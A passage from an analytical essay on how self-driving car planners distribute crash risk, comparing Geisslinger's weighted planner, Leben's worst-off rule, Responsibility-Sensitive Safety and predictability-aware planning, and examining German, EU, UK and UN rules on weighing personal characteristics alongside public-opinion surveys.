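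Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with the weights from his survey. The table shows the total harm in the accidents that occurred, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The column for other vehicles is the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to unprotected people.

| Planner | Self-driving car | Other vehicles | Unprotected people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
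| No cost for risk | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Considering risk at all made the largest difference. Even the selfish planner nearly halved total harm, because avoiding collisions usually protects both sides. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people.

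Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from unprotected people to the self-driving car, but by his figures more of it moved to people in other vehicles. Harm to unprotected people fell by 1.91, while harm rose by 0.51 in the self-driving car and by 1.07 in other vehicles. This may still be a good trade, but most of the extra harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the self-driving car.

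The combination did little better than minimising total risk alone. It reduced harm to unprotected people by a further 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31. A few accidents could easily account for such small differences, and Geisslinger and colleagues warn that they had little accident data.

The scenarios were also unusually hard, and they were unrealistic because other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. A vehicle behind might run into it even if any real driver would have braked. The harm figures presumably come from the same harm model the planner uses, since a simulation has no injured people to examine. If that model underestimates the harm from some kind of collision, the planner will give that harm too little weight and the evaluation won't reveal the mistake.

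### Priority for the worst-off

Derek Leben's rule from the case of the two motorcyclists uses only this principle. It makes the lowest chance of survival as high as possible. Leben, who later examined Geisslinger's dissertation, based the rule on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people who didn't know their own position in society would agree to protect whoever ended up worst off.

Keeling objects that Leben's rule gives too much weight to the worst-off person. Suppose one action gives one person a 10 per cent chance of survival and ten others a 99 per cent chance each. Another action raises the first person's chance to 11 per cent but lowers the others' to 12 per cent. Leben's rule selects the second action, although expected deaths rise from 1 to about 9.7. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance might well reject that choice, since each of them is ten times as likely to be one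 of the others as to be the first person.

Geisslinger reports a related objection that the rule considers how likely people are to survive a collision but not how likely the collision is. His own term for the worst-off has the same defect. In simulations, the planner that used only this term caused nearly as much total harm as the one that ignored risk. It also harmed unprotected people more than the selfish planner did, although they are usually the worst-off in a collision. Because it ignored probabilities, it could avoid a terrible but very unlikely collision by accepting a slightly less harmful one that was much more likely. This is close to specification gaming, because the planner minimised the greatest possible harm but the most vulnerable people suffered more harm.

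### Limits and weighted sums

In a weighted sum, a large enough value of one term can outweigh any value of another. Geisslinger simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The further the car's speed fell below its target, the more risk the planner accepted to overtake, and it eventually pulled out. When he set a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 10 million, the car stayed behind the scooter. Such a limit needs no special rule for overtaking, but the planner has to look far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it could not properly assess the danger.

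Adding such limits to the combined planner reduced the harm in the 2,000 scenarios, but the strictest limit wasn't the best.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12.73 |

Geisslinger suggests that the increase at the end comes from the simulation, where other vehicles never react, so a car that slows down or stops can cause more accidents. The planner also drops the limit when every trajectory exceeds it, and then chooses among all of them by risk alone. Without this exception, it would have no trajectory to choose from when the car was in danger.

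Even the best of these limits would be a poor target, because a car that took a risk of 1 in 100,000 in every two-second stretch would accumulate a risk of about 1.8 per cent in an hour. This planner, however, still favours safer trajectories below the limit, because its cost function includes risk.

Another option is to rank rules strictly, so that the car considers a lower rule only after satisfying the higher ones. This prevents a small gain in speed from outweighing a person's safety, but it can have odd results under uncertainty. A car that ranks avoiding other vehicles above almost everything else might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escaping a collision, even though braking would have made the collision mild. The number of rules is also a practical problem. Censi and colleagues demonstrated a ranked rulebook with 15 rules but, according to Geisslinger, estimated that a city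 like Singapore would need about 200.

### Counting people's risk less when they are at fault

The responsibility term is the most open to gaming. Geisslinger and colleagues assign each road user a number r, from 0 to just below 1, and subtract that share of the person's risk from the total. A person can get a higher r for breaking traffic rules, for driving a heavy vehicle, or for having had more room to avoid the collision, like a driver who hits the car ahead. One aim is to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars in the knowledge that the cars will stop.

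As printed in the 2022 preprint, this term could reward a planner for endangering someone. With four road users, each unit of risk to a person adds a quarter of a unit to the average. If that person's r is 0.5, the responsibility term subtracts half a unit, because the preprint doesn't divide it by the number of road users. Counting only these two terms, raising the person's risk lowers the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues write that their choice of weight rules this out, but it does so only if the responsibility term is also divided by the number of road users, as in Geisslinger's dissertation. The term then subtracts an eighth of a unit, so raising the person's risk raises the cost. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, and they didn't test the term because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

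Even the corrected formula rewards the planner for choosing trajectories on which others would be at fault, since r depends on the trajectory. Suppose one trajectory puts a cyclist at a risk of 0.010, and the cyclist would not be at fault in a collision. Another puts the cyclist at a risk of 0.015, but the collision would happen where the cyclist has no right to be, so r is 0.5. The second risk counts as only 0.0075 in the total, so the planner prefers the second trajectory even though it is 50% riskier for the cyclist.

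The car also has to assign fault in a fraction of a second. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that it can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, so this term could have reduced the weight given to her risk, even though Uber knew people crossed there.

### Distance rules that avoid weighing harms

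Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) centres on responsibility and does not use a harm model. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a developer of driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a minimum standard that anyone could check. It sets rules on, for example, following distance, and if every car obeyed them, there would be no collisions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively.

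For a car following another, the idea is to leave enough room to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. Leaving out any acceleration while the following car reacts, the required gap is

d = vρ + v² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car, ρ is its reaction time and b is the deceleration it can reliably achieve. The car in front travels at speed u and has a maximum deceleration of B. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, b is 5 metres per second squared and B is 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 36 metres.

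*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used proof-checking software to show that the RSS rules prevent collisions in the direction of travel. This is a stronger result than any simulation of a weighted planner can give, but it holds only if the assumptions are true. If a company assumes that cars in front never brake harder than 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks to about 23 metres. The car still obeys the formula, but it may hit a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². With RSS, the numbers to check are therefore the assumed reaction times and braking rates, rather than the weights on harm.

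RSS also leaves open where the car should drive between the cyclist and the lorry, since it permits any position that keeps the required distance from both. Another part of the planner then selects the position. If that part optimises only for comfort and progress, it divides the risk between the two in a way that nobody decided on.

The definition of fault can also cause trouble. Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that cars that rely only on responsibility may put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. A car could follow every rule and still collide with someone who broke one, as when a robotaxi turns left in front of a speeding driver. Later work has tried to fill some of the gaps, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, lists one extension that reduces risk proactively and another that accounts for uncertain perception. RSS might work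 best as a filter that removes dangerous trajectories before a planner like Geisslinger's weighs the rest, although the planner would still need sound weights.

### How predictable the car is to others

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. A driver with the self-driving car in their blind spot can't predict what it will do, even if the car can see the driver. Tolksdorf and colleagues also claim that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This seems mistaken, since the planner's harm model gives a cyclist and a car's passenger different values for the same collision. But the planner does leave out how uncertain other people are about what the car will do.

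The planner calculates two risks for each pair of road users, one from the car's perspective and one from the other person's. It can minimise the car's risk, the others' risk or the average of both, while also trying to make progress. The tests used 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a motorway, with other drivers who were slightly, moderately or very uncertain about what the car would do.

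Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average risk lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because the car took on so much risk. These figures are estimates of risk, not counts of injuries, and the other road users again didn't react to the car.

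In one scenario, the car had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were more uncertain. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this a natural requirement for socially acceptable driving, and careful human drivers do much the same.

But the car's estimate of what others expect is another measurement that can be wrong. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other drivers predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage. On a real road, the car would have to infer whether a driver had noticed it. If it were too confident that the driver had, its measured risk would fall and it would push into gaps where the driver wasn't expecting it.

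## What the law lets a car weigh

Geisslinger and colleagues chose to leave age and gender out of their harm model. In Germany and the rest of the European Union, the law now settles part of that choice for the designers of driverless cars. Engineers have to turn the law's wording into software, which in effect makes it part of the car's specification, and as with any specification, a car can follow the wording but defeat its purpose.

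### Germany's rules for dilemmas

In 2016, Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The next year it published 20 rules for automated driving, some of which deal with unavoidable collisions. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It may not distinguish between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also thought that a choice between two lives depends too much on the situation to program in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

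The commission forbade setting victims off against one another, but allowed programming that generally reduces the number of people injured. These rules seem to conflict when a car swerves into one person to spare three, because it reduces injuries by setting victims off against one another. The commission reasoned that such programming may be justifiable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone knows who will be in which group, each person is more likely to be among the three, so the programming lowers everyone's risk. A car that steers towards riders with helmets fails this condition, because riders who always wear one bear more than their share of the risk.

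In 2021, parliament turned some of these rules into law by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the justice ministry's edition of the Act with amendments up to May 2026, lists three conditions for a driverless car's accident-avoidance system:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
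- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight people further by personal characteristics.

Read literally, "highest priority" in the second condition could mean that any risk to life outranks any other harm. A car would then have to choose a manoeuvre that is certain to paralyse a cyclist over one with a one in a million chance of killing a pedestrian. Hardly anyone would want this, but the Act sets no probability below which a risk to life stops taking priority.

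Parliament left out the commission's list of characteristics and its ban on offsetting victims. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the wording seems to let a car hit one person instead of three, though Germany's constitution may forbid this. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that killing innocent passengers to save others would violate their dignity. But German law also distributes chances of survival in advance, for example through the criteria for allocating donor organs, and lawyers don't generally regard this as a violation of dignity.

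### The European clause

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving driverless systems in the EU. It forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when the car cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk. The next clause forbids putting the protection of people inside the car above that of people outside it. That clause rules out a severity function that counts a passenger's death one and a half times as heavily as the death of someone outside the car, but it does not rule out one that favours people outside.

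The ban covers unavoidable risks as well as unavoidable collisions. A car passing between a cyclist and a lorry always puts someone at a small risk, so on a literal reading the ban also covers ordinary lane positioning. But the clause appears under the heading of emergency operation, which suggests a narrower reading. Anyone designing a planner that distributes risk throughout the journey would need to know which reading is right.

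Another clause comes close to describing what the Cruise car did in San Francisco. After an accident, a driverless car must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill in the safest possible place. Cruise's car stopped and then pulled over with a woman underneath. The regulation allows a car to resume normal operation after self-checks, which it might pass without detecting anyone underneath. The car must still minimise risks to other road users, so the regulation doesn't excuse moving with someone underneath, but a designer who followed this clause alone could build a car that does so.

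The Commission's research centre has published guidance on the regulation, but the main text of *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) offers none on the paragraph that contains these clauses. A later addendum with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) offers none either.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left these clauses unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Such a car must avoid every collision with a road user in its path, so the regulation makes no provision for a case where the car must choose between collisions.

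Many of the parking tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size, based on what the system can detect rather than who might be in the car park. If the system can't detect a toddler, the manufacturer could specify a larger object and pass those tests, although the approval authority sets the criteria for passing and could refuse to accept this.

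### Is a helmet a personal characteristic?

Neither the German Act nor the EU clause defines "personal characteristics". A narrow reading would leave out helmets, because a helmet is ordinarily thought of as equipment and the ethics commission's examples all describe a person's body or mind. But the ban is meant to stop cars from ranking people, and a broader reading would cover anything the car knows about an individual. British law also exempts Sikhs who wear turbans from wearing motorcycle helmets, so a car that takes helmets into account will tend to treat riders differently by religion, which is a protected characteristic.

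The word "weighting" causes more trouble. A car could value every life equally and use the helmet only to predict whether the rider will die. For each possible victim, it would calculate

score = w × p

where w is the value it gives to the person's life and p is the probability that the collision kills them. A designer could argue that the law bans only differences in w.

That argument would also permit the use of age. If p is 0.3 for a 70-year-old and 0.1 for a 20-year-old, in line with the figures Goodall quotes, and w is 1 for both, the car will choose to hit the younger person. Another car might be programmed with p wrongly set to 0.1 for both, but with w set to 3 for the older person and 1 for the younger. It would calculate the same scores and make the same choice. Nobody could tell from these choices which car was breaking the law, so a ban on unequal values of w achieves little unless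 it also limits what the car may use to predict deaths.

| Reading of the ban | May the car use helmets? | May it use age? |
|---|---|---|
| It may not value lives differently | Yes | Yes, to predict deaths |
| It may not use traits of body or mind | Yes | No |
| It may not use anything about the individual | No | No |

The middle reading fits the commission's examples best, but it still lets the car choose to hit the rider with the helmet. The EU regulation may encourage this, because it says the car's strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account. If vulnerability depends only on the type of road user, the two motorcyclists are equally vulnerable. If it means how badly a particular person would be hurt, the rider without a helmet deserves more protection, but so do old and frail people, and the car would have to consider banned characteristics to protect them. The regulation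 uses "shall" for the ban and only "should" for vulnerability, so the ban ought to prevail if they conflict.

### How a banned trait returns

Removing age from the software does not remove its influence. Suppose an injury model learns from crash records that include walking speed but not age. In an invented population, 80 per cent of slow walkers are old, compared with 10 per cent of fast walkers. A certain collision kills an old person with probability 0.30 and a younger one with probability 0.10, whatever their walking speed. The model will then learn these probabilities of death:

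slow walker: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

fast walker: 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.12

The difference is 0.14, compared with 0.20 if the model were given everyone's age. The car therefore steers towards fast walkers, who are mostly young, without receiving anyone's age. A young person who walks slowly because of an injury gets the same protection as most old people, but an old person who walks fast does not.

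Engineers can't simply exclude walking speed from the car's inputs, because the car needs it to predict where people will go. Height also helps a model predict injuries, because it affects which part of a pedestrian's body the car strikes, but it separates most children from adults. Even a planner that receives only a predicted injury score can favour one age group if the model behind that score has learned patterns tied to age.

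A designer could let the car use speed and height to avoid collisions, but have it predict the same injury for all road users of the same type in otherwise identical collisions. This would also remove the effect of the helmet. However, the car would then ignore information that might reduce the expected number of deaths.

Regulators could check for indirect weighting by running a simulated emergency twice, once with an old pedestrian and once with a young one. The simulated people would have to differ in height and gait as real people do, or the test would miss the effect of walking speed. Some differences in the car's response would then be legitimate. For example, the car may have to brake harder to avoid a slow walker, who stays in the road longer. Regulators would need to separate such differences from those caused by weighting one pedestrian's safety above the other's.

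### Careful and competent driving in Britain

British law starts from a standard of driving rather than a list of things a car may not weigh. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at improving road safety overall. The Department for Transport's consultation (2026) contains ten draft principles. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation closed on 9 September, so the final wording may differ. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

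None of the ten draft principles forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. Under Principle 6, the car should minimise the potential for harm, which favours hitting the rider with the helmet. But it should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which would protect helmet wearers if they count as a group. Under Principle 7, it should take particular care around people most at risk in a collision, including children, older adults and disabled people. This makes sense in ordinary driving, where a car should slow down near a school, but a planner that used the same priorities in an unavoidable collision would weigh people by age and disability.

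The standard of a careful driver doesn't help much when a car must choose between two motorcyclists, because a careful driver tries to avoid that dilemma and has no established way of resolving it. The standard is more useful for ordinary driving, though people disagree about whether it is strict enough. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

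The department plans to judge vehicles mainly by their behaviour, such as smooth control and anticipation of hazards. It rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics. It expects cars that behave like careful drivers to improve road safety. That is plausible, but the plan uses good behaviour as a proxy for safety, and a car might perform well in tests yet hit more cyclists on the road. The government must also assess the whole fleet's performance every year, which could reveal such a problem, but only after people have been hurt.

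### The United Nations and the United States

A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month. But participating countries have six months from 28 July to object (United Nations notice, 2026), so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

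The regulation, No. 185, also uses a competent and careful human driver as its general standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains that the regulation relies more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach suits software that meets many different situations, but it gives a company more room to choose which measurements support its argument.

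The drafters also discussed whose safety should count. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some participants asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft already listed animal behaviour that a car may have to handle, but a car can avoid a deer solely to protect its passengers.

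The United States supported the UN's work but isn't a party to the agreement under which Regulation No. 185 applies. A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, covers countries that belong to a separate agreement, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a framework that emphasises the safety case over any single measure of performance. A country that votes for such a text must consider it under its own procedures but doesn't have to adopt it.

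As of October 2026, no US federal rule appears to specify how a car should weigh one person's life against another's. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act against defects. A company could therefore probably programme its cars to hit the rider with a helmet rather than the one without, and a court would consider that choice only if somebody sued after a crash and found out how the software had decided.

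### What people say they want

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad and colleagues, is the largest study of public opinion on these dilemmas. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose who should die. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for people over animals agrees with the German rules, but the preference for the young conflicts with their ban on weighing people by age. Preferences varied between countries, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

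The players chose to take part, and young men were overrepresented, so the sample was not representative, despite its size. The game assumed that the car knew everyone's age and sometimes their occupation, and that the chosen person would certainly die. Players had to choose a victim and, unlike some participants in Bigman and Gray's experiment, could not ask for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues argued that governments should know when a rule may meet public resistance, not that they should simply follow the majority.

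In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon and colleagues report six online surveys of Americans. They found that people would rather own a car that protects them, but in one survey 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants were about a third as likely to consider buying a driverless car if the government required it to minimise deaths.

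Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a requirement could lead to deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and a rule for dilemmas would prevent 2 more. If the rule deterred 1 per cent of users, about 10 of those 1,000 deaths would no longer be prevented. The rule would save lives overall only if it deterred fewer than about 0.2 per cent of users.

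The EU rule might not deter that many people, because the survey participants were answering questions about hypothetical cars and deaths that were certain to happen. People who buy a real car or order a robotaxi may care more about price and convenience than about an extremely rare dilemma. The EU rule is also less demanding than the one in the surveys, because it forbids a car to put its passengers' lives first but does not explicitly require the car to sacrifice them to save more people.

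### Who should set the objective

The German and EU rules exclude some considerations but let companies write most of the objective. EU manufacturers also define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The regulation gives the example of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres an hour. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

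A fleet could meet a limit on total deaths by protecting its passengers more and cyclists less. As Ciuffo and colleagues explain, the manufacturer must also show that its system does not increase overall risk compared with manual driving in each safety-relevant type of situation. This makes it harder to offset dangerous overtaking of cyclists with safe motorway driving, but harm can still shift between the people involved in a single situation.

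The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) recommends a more open process. Each company would set out the principles behind its vehicle's design and behaviour in a "Safe and Ethical Operational Concept" and publish a summary. Independent reviewers could examine how the vehicle distributes risk, and a committee of experts and lay members would advise the regulators. The vehicle would also have to be designed so that people could explain the key decisions it made before a collision.

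Companies know best what their cars can detect and control, but they have a reason to favour their customers, and owners who choose their own settings have a reason to favour themselves. Parliaments have a better claim to decide what a car may not consider and whether passengers may come first, but they can't estimate injury probabilities for every collision. It would make sense for a company to propose those estimates and for a regulator to approve and publish them, along with the inputs the car may use. The regulator could then check injury records for each group of road users. Publishing the inputs is especially important for the ban on using personal characteristics, because two cars can make identical choices even if only one is programmed to give lives unequal weight.
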